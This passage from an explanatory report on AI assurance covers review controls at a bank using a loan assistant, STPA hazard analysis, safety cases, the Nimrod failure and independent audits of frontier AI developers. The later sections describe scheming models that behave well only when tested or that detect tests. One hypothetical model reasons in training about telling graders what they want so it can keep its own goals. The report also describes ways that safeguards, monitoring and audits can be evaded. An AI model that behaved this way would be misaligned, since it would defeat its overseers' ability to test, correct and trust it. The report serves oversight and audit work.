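The hold could work perfectly all year and still protect poorly against wrongful refusals, because it guarantees a review but not a careful one. So the bank adds another control: each week it slips 50 refusals it knows to be wrong into the queue and requires reviewers to catch at least 45.

An auditor can also examine the design of this control. If reviewers catch only 80% of such errors, they have about a 5% chance of passing in any week. If the bank planted only 20 cases and required 18 catches, the same reviewers would pass about 21% of the time. The larger test is better at detecting a weak team, but a team that catches exactly 90% would fail it in about 38% of weeks by chance. A sensible bank would therefore look at several weeks together before drawing conclusions. An auditor who confirmed only that the bank ran the test every Monday would not discover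 how often it gives the wrong result.

### What a simulated bank can show

Simons and Broniatowski used GPT-5.5 to simulate bank employees applying the NIST framework. The work of employees with little authority rarely led to decisions. The study also compared a conventional risk-scoring model with a copilot for underwriters, which is relevant to how well a management system can be connected to each.

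The model wrote five answers for each of the 24 combinations of four roles, two systems and three problems, 120 in all. The problems were a borderline lending decision with a weak justification, an apparent disparity in lending to a legally protected group, and staff who had come to rely too heavily on the system. A language model also scored the answers, in a separate step, using a rubric fixed in advance, with an instruction not to reward polish, length or fluent use of the framework's vocabulary.

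| Answers that met the full standard | Risk-scoring model | Copilot |
|---|---|---|
| The framework fitted the system as people used it | 60 of 60 | 33 of 60 |
| The work improved what the bank could see, decide or correct | 27 of 60 | 30 of 60 |
| The work plausibly reduced a risk | 17 of 60 | 5 of 60 |

The copilot answers improved the bank's governance about as often as the others, but they led to a plausible reduction in risk much less often. Of the copilot answers that improved governance, 19 lacked a full fit between framework and system, and none of those led to a plausible reduction in risk. Simons and Broniatowski attribute this to the copilot's diffuse influence on underwriters' judgement, which makes it harder to specify a correction than when a bank can adjust a threshold. When the problem was over-reliance on the copilot, the fit was full in 16 of 20 answers, but the simulated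 staff could still describe only the drift and not a convincing way to stop it.

The result about authority follows partly from the study's design, because the prompts gave the roles different amounts of authority and the scorer gave full marks only to answers that connected the work to someone with authority to act. Each simulated employee also wrote alone, and no executive received the system owner's warning. The scores therefore reflected whether an answer described a believable route to a decision, not whether a warning would reach an executive. The p-values for the differences between roles, below one in a million, describe how GPT-5.5 responds to these prompts, and more answers from the same model would lower them without adding any information about banks.

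The study is still useful as an inexpensive way to develop hypotheses. It suggests a bank should expect more trouble governing a copilot than a scoring model, even with the same framework and equally capable staff. Simons and Broniatowski recommend testing this with real lending teams next. They also advise NIST to connect each activity in its guidance to the decision it should improve, the person who can make that decision and the corrections available. A bank could apply this advice to its own procedures without waiting for further research.

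### A certified organisation and an untested product

An applicant who sees an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate on the bank's website learns nothing directly about the loan assistant. *AI Assurance strategies for black box models*, a Compact article for IT auditors, makes this objection, noting that ISO/IEC 42006 covers audits of management systems and not the assurance of individual AI systems. It concludes that neither standard is enough on its own for the EU AI Act.

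The objection is correct, and the standard's rules strengthen it. The bank chooses the scope, decides which risks it can accept and may leave out reference controls if it gives reasons. Two banks with the same certificate could therefore tolerate very different rates of wrongful refusal. The certifier samples records and may never look at the system a particular customer uses.

Compact suggests that auditors both examine the process behind an AI system, including governance, data quality and human oversight, and test the system's behaviour by giving it difficult inputs and checking whether its answers are consistent and free of bias. Its example is an invented lender whose system approves some applicants automatically, rejects others and sends the rest to staff. The article argues that auditors can start now, without waiting for complete standards.

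*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) shows how the second kind of testing can start from a written requirement. It matches one risk, the leaking of personal data, to items in seven outside frameworks, including Article 15 of the AI Act. The test places an email address in the material given to a model and measures how often the model reveals it. An early version of GPT-4 revealed the address in 0% of trials when the prompt contained no example of such a leak, in 51% after one example and in 84% after three. The method converts these rates into severity scores of 1, 4 and 5 and grades the model on the worst score, which gives it an E, the lowest grade. Averaging the three rates to 45% would have hidden both the model's good behaviour without examples and how easily a few examples changed it.

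This chain uses real measurements, but they come from a published benchmark, not an audit of a working product. Galdon Clavell and colleagues, who work for the audit firm Eticas, describe their severity thresholds as a first attempt. Eticas publishes much of its list of risks but keeps most of its thresholds private, so outsiders can't check how it would grade other risks.

Connecting a management system to the software partly answers the objection, because the process then produces evidence about the product. A business customer of the bank could ask whether the certificate covers the loan assistant, and then ask for the release record of the version in use, with its test results, overrides and unresolved faults. If the bank can supply the record, the customer has evidence about both the organisation and the product. This evidence still covers only the risks the bank thought to test. ISO/IEC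 42001 requires a risk assessment but lets the organisation choose the method, and a bank that never considers applicants who abandon their applications will have no controls, tests or log entries for them.

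## Hazard analysis and safety cases: arguing from how the system can fail

Safety engineers start from the harm and work back to the procedures. At the bank, they would ask which outcomes are unacceptable and how the assistant, the software, the reviewers and the managers could together produce one. This structured search is a hazard analysis. A safety case builds on it to argue, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The case of the applicants who give up when the assistant asks for more documents is a good test of this approach.

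Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965 (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), and makers of aircraft, railways and cars now prepare them too. AI companies have been quicker to adopt safety cases than the hazard analysis that should come first. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) found that the companies' published frameworks mentioned expert workshops, internal discussions and forecasting, but described no systematic way of identifying hazards.

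### From losses to causes

The MIT engineer Nancy Leveson developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method of hazard analysis that treats safety as a problem of control. Accidents happen when people and machines fail to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as intended.

The analysts begin with losses, the harms that people with a stake in the system would find unacceptable, and state them without mentioning causes. For the loan assistant, one loss is that a creditworthy person goes without a loan, and another is that someone takes on a loan they can't repay. Who writes this list matters, because a bank working alone might think only of bad debts and fines.

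The analysts then look for hazards. In STPA, a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. One hazard at the bank is that it closes a creditworthy person's application without a sound decision, which leads to a loss if the applicant has no other lender and doesn't appeal. Reversing this hazard gives the constraint that the bank must never close such an application without a sound decision. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) applies the same step to highly capable AI models. One of its constraints is that safeguards and oversight must always match or exceed what the deployed model can actually do. Such constraints give the analysts something specific to try to break, even if they sound obvious.

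Next, the analysts draw the control structure, a map of who or what controls whom. Instructions run down the map and feedback runs up.

```
Lending managers
   ↓ staffing, daily targets            ↑ number of completed reviews
Reviewers
   ↓ confirm or overturn a refusal      ↑ recommendation, reasons, income
Loan software and assistant
   ↓ loan, refusal, document request    ↑ application, payslips, appeals
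Applicants
```

The map already shows that managers never find out when a refused applicant would have repaid. They learn about a bad loan when the repayments stop, but otherwise they see only the number of completed reviews.

The analysts ask how each instruction on the map could become unsafe. Mylius lists four ways this can happen, which the table applies to a reviewer's power to overturn a refusal.

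| How the action becomes unsafe | At the bank |
|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The reviewer confirms the refusal of someone who could repay |
| Someone takes it when it causes a hazard | The reviewer overturns a sound refusal, and the applicant gets a loan they can't afford |
| It comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order | The reviewer overturns the refusal after the software has sent the letter |
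| It lasts too long or stops too soon | An override meant for one application stays active for the applicant's later ones |

Asking the same questions about document requests shows why some applicants give up. A request with no end date lasts too long, and when the applicant gives up, the bank has in effect closed the application without anyone making a decision on it.

Finally, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen. A reviewer may confirm a wrong refusal because 58 seconds is too short to check it, or because managers want the queue empty by evening. The assistant may also have misread a payslip. If the reviewer's screen shows the income as the assistant read it, the reviewer will check the refusal against the same wrong figure that caused it.

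In failure mode and effects analysis, an older method, analysts go through a system part by part and ask how each part could fail and what would follow. This would work well for the hold in the loan software, which an engineer might forget to connect. It is less likely to reveal the payslip problem, where the screen correctly displays the figure it received and the reviewer correctly applies the lending rules to that figure. A good team could still find this problem by treating the reviewer as a part that can fail, so the methods differ mainly in what they lead analysts to look at.

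Some evidence suggests that STPA is worth the effort. Mylius cites a Google pilot in which two engineers spent five months, part-time, analysing the reliability of a service. They found defects whose earlier discovery would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. That is a good result for the time spent, but Google judged the benefit in hindsight, and the pilot doesn't show what the same engineers would have found with another method.

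### A small safety case for the loan assistant

Engineers often draw safety cases in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), a diagram that connects a top claim to smaller claims and then to evidence. Hirata and Nadjm-Tehrani, in *Combining GSN and STPA for Safety Arguments*, join the two methods, so that the hazards an analysis finds become claims that someone has to support. The bank's case could fit on one page:

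- **Top claim:** In retail lending at this bank, with staff reviewing refusals, no more than 1% of the applicants who leave without a loan met the lending criteria.
- **Subclaim A:** About 5% of the assistant's recommended refusals are wrong. *Evidence:* experienced staff decided a random sample of 1,000 again and found 50 errors.
- **Subclaim B:** Reviewers catch about 90% of wrong refusals. *Evidence:* over ten weeks they caught 450 of 500 planted errors.
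- **Subclaim C:** No refusal leaves the bank without a review. *Evidence:* a program compared every refusal letter with the review log.
- **Assumptions:** The live settings match the tested ones, the queue stays near 1,000 cases a day, and the lending criteria are themselves sound.

Of the 1,000 refusals recommended in a day, about 50 are wrong, and the reviewers catch 45 of those. The other five go out among 955 letters, an error rate of about 0.5%, which is within the limit. The error rate would stay within the limit as long as reviewers caught at least 81% of the wrong refusals.

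The 1% limit also needs a defence. British safety regulation often requires companies to reduce a risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Under that principle, a bank that could halve its wrongful refusals by hiring one more reviewer couldn't defend stopping at 1%.

### Two defeaters and the changes they force

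A defeater is a reason that, if true, would cast doubt on a claim or an inference in the case. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) sorts defeaters by target. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think a claim is false, and an undermining defeater is a reason to distrust the evidence. An undercutting defeater is a gap in the reasoning, so the conclusion could be wrong even if the evidence is good.

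**The planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones.** This undermines the evidence for subclaim B. Suppose a sceptical colleague finds that 20 of the 50 wrong refusals in the random sample came from misread payslips, while none of the planted errors did. The bank then plants 100 misread payslips, and reviewers catch only 30. At that rate, on an average day they would miss 14 of the 20 misreadings and three of the other 30 errors, so 17 of the 967 letters (1.8%) would be wrong and the top claim would fail.

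The reviewers' screen shows them the wrong income, so telling them to be more careful wouldn't help. The bank has to change the screen so that reviewers see the payslip and enter the income themselves before the recommendation appears. If this takes three minutes per case, the bank needs seven reviewers instead of two.

**An applicant can lose a loan without receiving a refusal.** All three subclaims are about refusals, so they don't fully support the top claim. Suppose 50 applicants a day never answer a request for documents. Staff decide 200 of these applications and find that 40 met the criteria, which suggests that about ten qualified applicants a day are lost this way. Even if the new screen brings the wrong letters back down to five a day, 15 of the 1,005 people who leave without a loan each day should have had one, or 1.5%. The bank changes the software so that an unanswered request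 enters the review queue after 14 days. A reviewer then decides from the documents the bank already has, or phones the applicant.

The bank has to repeat its tests after both changes, since the new screen could cause new mistakes. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) describe the general rule in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*. A team must refute a defeater with evidence, or else change the argument or the system. Changing the argument is often much easier. The bank could restrict its top claim to people who receive a refusal letter, which would make the claim true, but ten creditworthy people a day would still go without a loan. Readers of a revised safety case should therefore check whether the developer changed the system or only narrowed the claim.

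### When an assumption stops being true

Seven reviewers have 3,360 minutes in an eight-hour day, enough for 1,120 cases at three minutes each. The queue is now 1,050 cases, including the abandoned applications. If an advertising campaign pushes it to 1,300, reviewers will have about two minutes and 35 seconds per case. The evidence would then no longer support the top claim, even if nobody had yet found an additional wrongful refusal.

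In a dynamic safety case, engineers connect assumptions like this to live measurements and reopen the argument when one fails. The limit of 1,120 cases is a validity condition, a stated fact that must stay true for the conclusion to hold. Brundage and colleagues want audit findings to include such conditions and to lapse automatically when an important one fails. The idea is older than AI governance. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* describes the safety case as a "living argument" and notes that engineers often leave assumptions unstated, which makes it hard to tell what a change affects.

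The bank can learn from monitoring that a condition has failed, but it must decide in advance what happens next. For instance, the software could hold any cases beyond the day's first 1,120 until the next day, so that reviewers still have three minutes for each while managers decide whether to hire. Without such a rule, the bank may reopen the safety case and do no more than schedule a meeting.

### Inability, safeguards and trustworthiness

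Interest in safety cases for frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models, has grown since 2024. The UK government's AI Security Institute made them a research topic that year, and its researchers have since published templates and sketches for particular arguments. Most arguments take one of three forms.

An argument from inability is that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it. One of the institute's templates makes this argument about cyberattacks. The argument doesn't depend on trusting filters or the model's intentions, but its evidence comes from tests, which may not reveal everything a model can do. It also gets harder to make as models improve. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the AI company's second such report, notes that Anthropic's best task-based tests of automated research had saturated. The models scored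 close to the maximum, so the tests could no longer show that a model was unable to do the work.

In an argument from safeguards, the developer accepts that a model may be capable of harm but claims that measures around it, such as filters, access limits and monitoring, keep the risk acceptable. The developer has to show both that each safeguard works in tests and that it is running everywhere people use the model. The institute's researchers have also sketched a version of this argument for models that might try to evade the safeguards.

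An argument from trustworthiness is that the model could cause harm but wouldn't. Feakins and colleagues cite research by OpenAI and the evaluation group Apollo Research on scheming, where a model covertly pursues aims its developer doesn't want. In that research, a training method reduced the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. A developer might accept the residual risk, which is the risk that remains after every control. Arguments from trustworthiness are the hardest to support, because a model may behave well only when it recognises that it is being tested.

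Feakins and colleagues at the University of York object that AI researchers use the term "safety case" without adopting enough of the method. In most of the AI work they reviewed, the developer argues for releasing a finished model because tests found nothing too dangerous. In aerospace, by comparison, they say engineers trust an engine because of decisions made throughout its design, not just because it hasn't failed in tests. Their own example divides the argument between development, deployment and the period after release, so it includes choices that a developer can't easily revisit once the model exists, such as what data to train on. They also criticise a published template that claims "no risk" of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough.

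The comparison with aerospace is limited because an engineer can usually calculate why a turbine blade will hold, whereas AI developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it. AI developers will therefore rely more on tests than aviation engineers do, even if they follow the York method from the start. Feakins and colleagues accept that many of their field's quantitative methods may not transfer to AI, and point out that multiplying probability by severity breaks down if any chance of human extinction counts as infinitely bad.

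In Assurance 2.0, the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby (2022) concentrate on the argument itself. They ask developers to search for defeaters, record how they resolved each one, and list any residual doubts. Bloomfield and Rushby assign probabilities only to arguments that are already sound, so a high probability can't make up for a missing step. Barrett and colleagues apply the method to frontier AI and also propose investigating the most threatening defeaters first, so that a team learns sooner if a deployed system is unsafe and people are exposed to it for less time.

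### What developers have published

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) uses all three kinds of argument. The company accepts the risk from a model that stays below its capability thresholds, because the model "should not possess the capabilities" to contribute substantially to severe harm. If a model reaches a critical threshold, Google must assess the remaining risk using a safety case. For one lower threshold, which concerns models acting against their developers' intentions, Google can also argue that a model is very unlikely to have the necessary tendencies.

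Under the framework, Google also repeats the assessment for a later version of a model if that version is materially more capable and Google believes the change could undermine its reasons for accepting the risk. This is close to a dynamic safety case, but the trigger is a change in capability, so Google would have to discover a disconnected filter in some other way, such as through its monitoring after release.

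Google can also take other companies' models into account. If similarly capable models are already public with few safeguards, it may judge that its own release adds little risk. This is a reasonable argument about the effect of one release, but it does not show that the model is safe, and several companies could each justify their releases by pointing to the others. The underlying estimates are also rough. In a report on its Gemini 3 Pro model, Google DeepMind called its estimates of harm from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats "highly uncertain" because there is so little historical data.

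Anthropic sets out its arguments in risk reports, the first of which appeared in February 2026. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the part about models automating research and development, with access to some unpublished material. METR (2026) found that the report didn't adequately support its conclusion that the risk of catastrophe was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. METR criticised the survey's small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. It also found that the report's reasoning overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before automating it completely, which could also be dangerous.

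METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low, citing its own evaluations and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. Its review shows that a correct conclusion isn't enough, because a survey that couldn't detect danger will produce the same reassuring result if the next model is more dangerous. METR expected Anthropic to revise the published report. The review could improve the argument, but it appeared in May, when the model was already in use, too late to influence the original release.

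Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of a report on whether its Claude Opus 4.6 model might sabotage the company's work. In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR found the evidence generally clear but asked for more analysis in places. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's framework for severe risks, now has a section on how to choose external reviewers and what access to give them. However, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, a trust with the authority to request an external review of the August report had not done so.

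A correction in the August report shows how a safeguards argument can fail. Over eleven months, Anthropic ran 133 million chats with contractors while its filters against biological weapons were off, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The chats took place on platforms where contractors rate a model's answers. Anthropic admitted that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", and raised its assessment of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low".

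Better tests of the filters wouldn't have revealed this, because the filters weren't running. An STPA control structure would have led analysts to ask which filters applied to the contractors, but only if they had remembered to include the contractors in it. Anthropic deserves some credit for correcting a published conclusion, since a company that treated the report as paperwork would have little reason to do so.

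### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006 and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The fire most probably started when leaking fuel touched a hot pipe. *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave, examined how an aircraft with a recent safety case could have such a flaw.

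The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a Ministry of Defence team had drawn up the safety case between 2001 and 2005. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" and concluded that a careful safety case would have prevented the accident. BAE Systems left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and misled its customer into thinking the work was complete. The fire hazard was among those left open and unclassified, and the ministry's team later rated it "Tolerable". The defence company QinetiQ, acting as independent adviser, signed off BAE's work without reading any of BAE's reports.

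Haddon-Cave blamed a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. People who already believed the aircraft was safe treated the safety case as a form to complete. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), Haddon-Cave added that the engineers and crews at the Nimrod's home base had no part in writing the case, and that very few knew it existed. The bank would make the same mistake if it wrote its safety case without asking the two reviewers how long they spend on each refusal.

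In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), Nancy Leveson argues that the format itself encourages this failure. She defines a safety case as an argument for why a system is safe. People who have to write such an argument tend to look for evidence that supports it and overlook evidence against it, which psychologists call confirmation bias. At the bank, an employee who has to show that reviewers catch errors might plant the kinds of error that reviewers usually catch, without meaning to cheat. *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research finding that it is "extremely difficult, or even impossible" to keep this bias out.

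Leveson also objects to trying to prove a system safe after its design is complete, when the findings are expensive to act on. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) notes that these criticisms closely match Haddon-Cave's. STPA partly answers them, since analysts use it to look for ways a system could cause a loss and can start before the system is built. But a company can run STPA and then write a one-sided safety case from the results, or stop listing unsafe actions when the list becomes inconvenient.

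Another of Leveson's claims is weaker. Wilkinson, in *The use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation*, quotes the 2011 paper's claim that some industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had "much higher accident rates". Offshore drilling is dangerous under any form of regulation, so comparing it with other industries provides little evidence about safety cases.

According to Feakins and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argues that safety cases have bad effects on how developers think, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Mylius reports that Greenblatt also doubts AI companies will manage to produce cases that justify high confidence. If he is right, a company under pressure to release a model might write a weak case and describe it as a strong one.

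### Do the remedies work?

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, and in the 2017 speech called them "invaluable" when used properly. The Nimrod Review recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, writing them in-house and giving front-line staff a major role. The new name was meant to remind people that they were managing a risk instead of assuming safety. Feakins and colleagues report that the Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases.

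Independent challenge is the most common response to bias. It can work, as in METR's review, where outsiders found a miscounted answer and a missing scenario that Anthropic's staff hadn't corrected. But the Nimrod also had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, whose independence didn't help because its staff didn't read the reports.

Explicit defeaters address a different part of the failure. Under the rule that Barrett and colleagues describe, a case is incomplete until the team has either dismissed each potential defeater or accepted it as a residual doubt. This rule would have prevented anyone from signing off the Nimrod case with 40% of its hazards open. But it might not have saved the aircraft, because the ministry's team eventually closed the fire hazard by calling it tolerable. *Defeater Cards* (2026) therefore asks teams to record why they dismissed a defeater, how serious it would be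 if true and which assumptions they relied on. It also warns of "confidence-inflating" defeaters, which are superficial doubts that make a case look more rigorous than it is.

Few published safety cases record doubts about their own arguments, known as defeaters. For *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025), researchers searched two decades of literature and often found partial cases that didn't mention defeaters. They collected six safety arguments from ten papers, some from their own work on small drones. Companies may record more doubts in private versions, but outsiders can't learn from those.

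Assurance 2.0 goes further and has people write a counter-case, an argument that the system is unsafe. At the bank, two employees could spend a week trying to show that creditworthy people are losing loans, with access to the live software and permission to phone former applicants. They would probably find the abandoned applications quickly, because they would be looking for people without loans instead of checking refusals. It would help if their manager judged them by the problems they found and had no stake in the assistant's launch.

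There is little evidence on whether these methods make systems safer. Sujan (2016) notes studies suggesting that evidence for safety cases as a regulatory tool was lacking. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who develop and teach the method, call the empirical evidence for its value weak in *Safety Cases*. They reject some criticisms, such as the idea that engineers only write safety cases at the end of a project, but consider the risk of confirmation bias credible. They also point out that most other safety activities lack good evidence, so the useful comparison is with whatever else a company could do with the same money.

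Habli and colleagues outline a study that would make this comparison for aircraft software. Some teams would write a structured safety argument, while others would keep a detailed hazard log or produce the records that an existing standard requires. Researchers would then count safety incidents caused by the software over five years. Habli and colleagues suggest that a more rigorous argument might add little for a familiar braking system but reduce incidents for a new system that steers an aircraft on the ground without a pilot. If so, structured safety arguments should be most useful for systems as unfamiliar as frontier AI models, but such a study would be expensive and nobody has run one on those models.

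A smaller experiment could test the remedies. Researchers could take a finished safety case, remove one serious hazard and the evidence about it, and give the altered case to several teams with equal time and access to the system. Some teams would check the case for completeness, and others would try to prove the system unsafe. If the second group found the missing hazard much more often, companies would have a good reason to pay people to write counter-cases. The experiment would not show whether managers act on the findings.

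## Independent audits with access inside the company

An outsider who reads the bank's safety case can check the arithmetic but can't verify that reviewers caught 450 of 500 planted errors, because only the bank can open the logs that contain the evidence. Advocates of independent audits want an outside auditor to open those logs and report what they contain.

Brundage and colleagues argue that independent auditors should examine confidential material at companies that build frontier AI and publish conclusions that others can rely on, as financial auditors do with company accounts. They define frontier AI as general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the best. A company's own staff know its systems well, but they work under pressure to meet launch dates, and close colleagues may stop raising doubts. Outsiders have less reason to hold back, but most see only what any customer sees,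 so they can't find out exactly how the company ran a test or whether it left an unwelcome result out of its report. Some details need to stay confidential, because a full description of a filter against biological weapons, for example, would help people get past it.

AI companies accept much of this in principle. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a protection against blind spots. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, adds that outside assessments can't replace internal safety work, because internal teams know their systems better. Brundage and colleagues cite tests by British and American government institutes that found safety problems, which the developers fixed before release. Those developers had agreed to the tests, so the examples are weak evidence of how an unwilling company would respond.

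### Accurate findings, wrong conclusions

An audit can be accurate about everything it covers and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues describe four ways this kind of abstraction error can happen.

An auditor may examine only one of a frontier company's models, though the company also runs cheaper variants, versions for particular customers, and unreleased models that its own engineers use. The auditor might find that the public chatbot refuses to help with cyberattacks, while the engineers use a more capable version that has no filters and is allowed to change the company's code. A company can easily overlook some of its own systems, as Anthropic did with its contractor platforms, where the filters against biological weapons were off.

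Configuration drift can make an audit finding out of date. This would happen at the bank if an engineer forgot to connect the hold to a new version of the assistant. At a frontier company, loosening a filter may be enough to make a finding out of date, even if the model hasn't changed.

Safe parts can also combine into something unsafe. A model may refuse to plan a fraud but agree to list a firm's suppliers, draft a polite payment reminder and build a login page. Software that gives the model these tasks separately could use the results to commit the fraud. Conversely, strong controls can keep the risk low even when the model inside them is dangerous on its own. In both cases, testing the model in isolation would give the wrong estimate of the risk.

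Finally, a company may protect its product better than its secrets. It might guard the public chatbot with passwords, usage limits and monitoring for abuse, but leave the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) on a poorly protected server. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without the company's filters. According to the paper, at least two frontier AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

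### Models, hardware and governance

To avoid these errors, Brundage and colleagues want a lead auditor to combine evidence about the company's models and systems, its computing hardware and its governance.

Models and systems include the filters, instructions and security around each model, and the versions still in development. Hardware matters because training a large model takes a lot of computing, which is hard to hide from someone who knows what every chip was doing. Suppose a company has 100,000 AI chips and can account for 93% of last year's use. The other 7% is equivalent to 7,000 chips running for a year, or 84,000 chips running for a month. The gap might come from poor record-keeping or from training a large model that the auditor doesn't know about.

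Governance covers who can approve or stop a release, how the company responds to incidents and whether staff feel able to object. Examining it also helps an auditor decide how far to trust the company's other evidence. For example, a release checklist might record that the safety team approved a model on 3 May, while hardware records show that it was already answering customers on 1 May. An auditor who examined only the checklist would conclude that the release process worked.

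### The four AI Assurance Levels

How much an auditor can conclude depends on time and access, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs). The table gives their description of each level and their January 2026 estimate of when it would be feasible.

| Level | Duration | Access | Main methods | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Answers from several versions of one system, with filters on or off, and some internal documents | Private tests, limited red teaming, interviews with key staff | Already |
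| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | A partial view inside key systems, safety cases, incident records, samples of logs, staff in several departments | Repeating some of the company's own tests, heavier red teaming, comparing policies with actual decisions | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models, training data and relevant internal messages, with authority to examine any decision | Continuous automated monitoring, review of major decisions as they happen | Possibly early 2027 |
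| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across all infrastructure, short-notice visits to facilities | Several independent audit teams, hardware checks, unannounced inspections, rewards for whistleblowers | Possibly late 2027 |

The paper calls the dates for the top two levels uncertain and makes them depend on significant investment starting soon.

At AAL-1, an auditor can find dangerous abilities that appear in standard tests, and obvious gaps between a company's policies and its documents. The auditor still takes most of the company's statements on trust. The auditor could fairly conclude, for example, that three weeks of testing found no evidence that one system could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack.

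An AAL-2 auditor relies mainly on evidence they gather directly, and can detect carelessness, selective reporting of test results and differences between policy and practice. But they can detect these problems only in the areas they sample, so a system without safeguards can still go unnoticed. An AAL-2 audit also assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor.

AAL-3 drops most of that assumption. With continuous access and a full account of computing use, auditors should be able to detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs. They could still miss concealment by a company that had tampered with the monitoring equipment. AAL-4 is for situations where the auditor must assume the company will take every opportunity to cheat, such as verifying a safety agreement between the United States and China. Even at this level, a completely new method of evasion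 might succeed.

A high level means high confidence in the audit's conclusion, including a conclusion that the company's safeguards are poor. Customers could easily misread "AAL-3" as a safety grade, so an audit report needs to state the level and the verdict separately. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They describe the levels as "preliminary sketches" and suggest measuring whether different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence. Without such measurements, two AAL-2 audits might deserve quite different amounts of trust.

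### Black-box, grey-box and white-box access

With black-box access, an auditor can send a model questions and read its answers, but can't see how it produced them. Grey-box access reveals some of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the scores it gave to possible next words. With white-box access, the auditor can examine everything, including the weights, the design and the training data.

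The boundaries between access categories are loose. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts written reasoning as grey-box access in its glossary but as black-box access in its description of AAL-1. An audit report should therefore list what the auditor could see and change, rather than give only the label.

Apollo Research's *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) points out that black-box tests can show how a model behaves, while white-box methods may also help explain why. Suppose a model refuses 1,000 requests to help make a dangerous chemical. It may lack the ability to help, or it may have the ability but have learned to refuse. An auditor with deeper access can test a version without the refusals, or retrain a copy to see how quickly the ability appears. Apollo Research (2026) gives another reason for white-box access, which is that some models can detect tests and behave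 more safely during them.

Outside evaluators often have too little access to test models rigorously. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, says that Apollo, METR and the American government's testing centre lack both the time and the model access to do so. The EU's AI Act may help, as it mentions access through a model's API and "further appropriate technical means and tools". According to the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group that supports the change, draft rules specify that these means include the model's weights, the infrastructure that runs it, and any access that the provider gives its own employees.

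### Is the audited model the deployed one?

A company could give an auditor a model that behaves cautiously and its customers a different one, deliberately or through a mistake in a release. AAL-2 requires auditors to check for this. One method is to build a statistical signature by asking both models the same questions many times and comparing how often each answer appears.

Suppose the audited model recommends the first of two similar products 60% of the time, and the deployed model does so 50% of the time. The auditor would need about 390 answers from each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. Combining many questions makes the test more sensitive. The auditor should collect the deployed model's answers through ordinary customer accounts, because a company that recognises the auditor's account could send the auditor's questions to the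 audited model instead.

A match doesn't show that the rest of the product is the same. Brundage and colleagues note that there has been little research on how outsiders can detect changes to a system's instructions or filters. The auditor needs the live settings to check for those changes, as in the release log at the bank.

A stronger check uses cryptography. The company records a digital fingerprint of the audited model's files. The fingerprint would change if anyone altered the files. The company then has to prove that the computers serving customers run files with the same fingerprint. Some techniques could provide this proof without revealing the model, but they still take too much computing to be practical at scale.

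### Risks that arise during training

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that outsiders should also examine how a model developed during training, because even full access to the finished model may come too late. Its main concern is scheming. A model that misbehaves only when it won't be caught, and whose reasoning nobody can interpret, could pass every test of the final version. An earlier version might have been easier to catch.

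For example, halfway through training, a model might write in its reasoning that it should give the graders the answers they want so that it can keep its own goals. The developer notices and adds training examples with more acceptable reasoning, and such passages disappear. An auditor who sees only the final model would have no reason to investigate whether the model lost those goals or only stopped writing about them.

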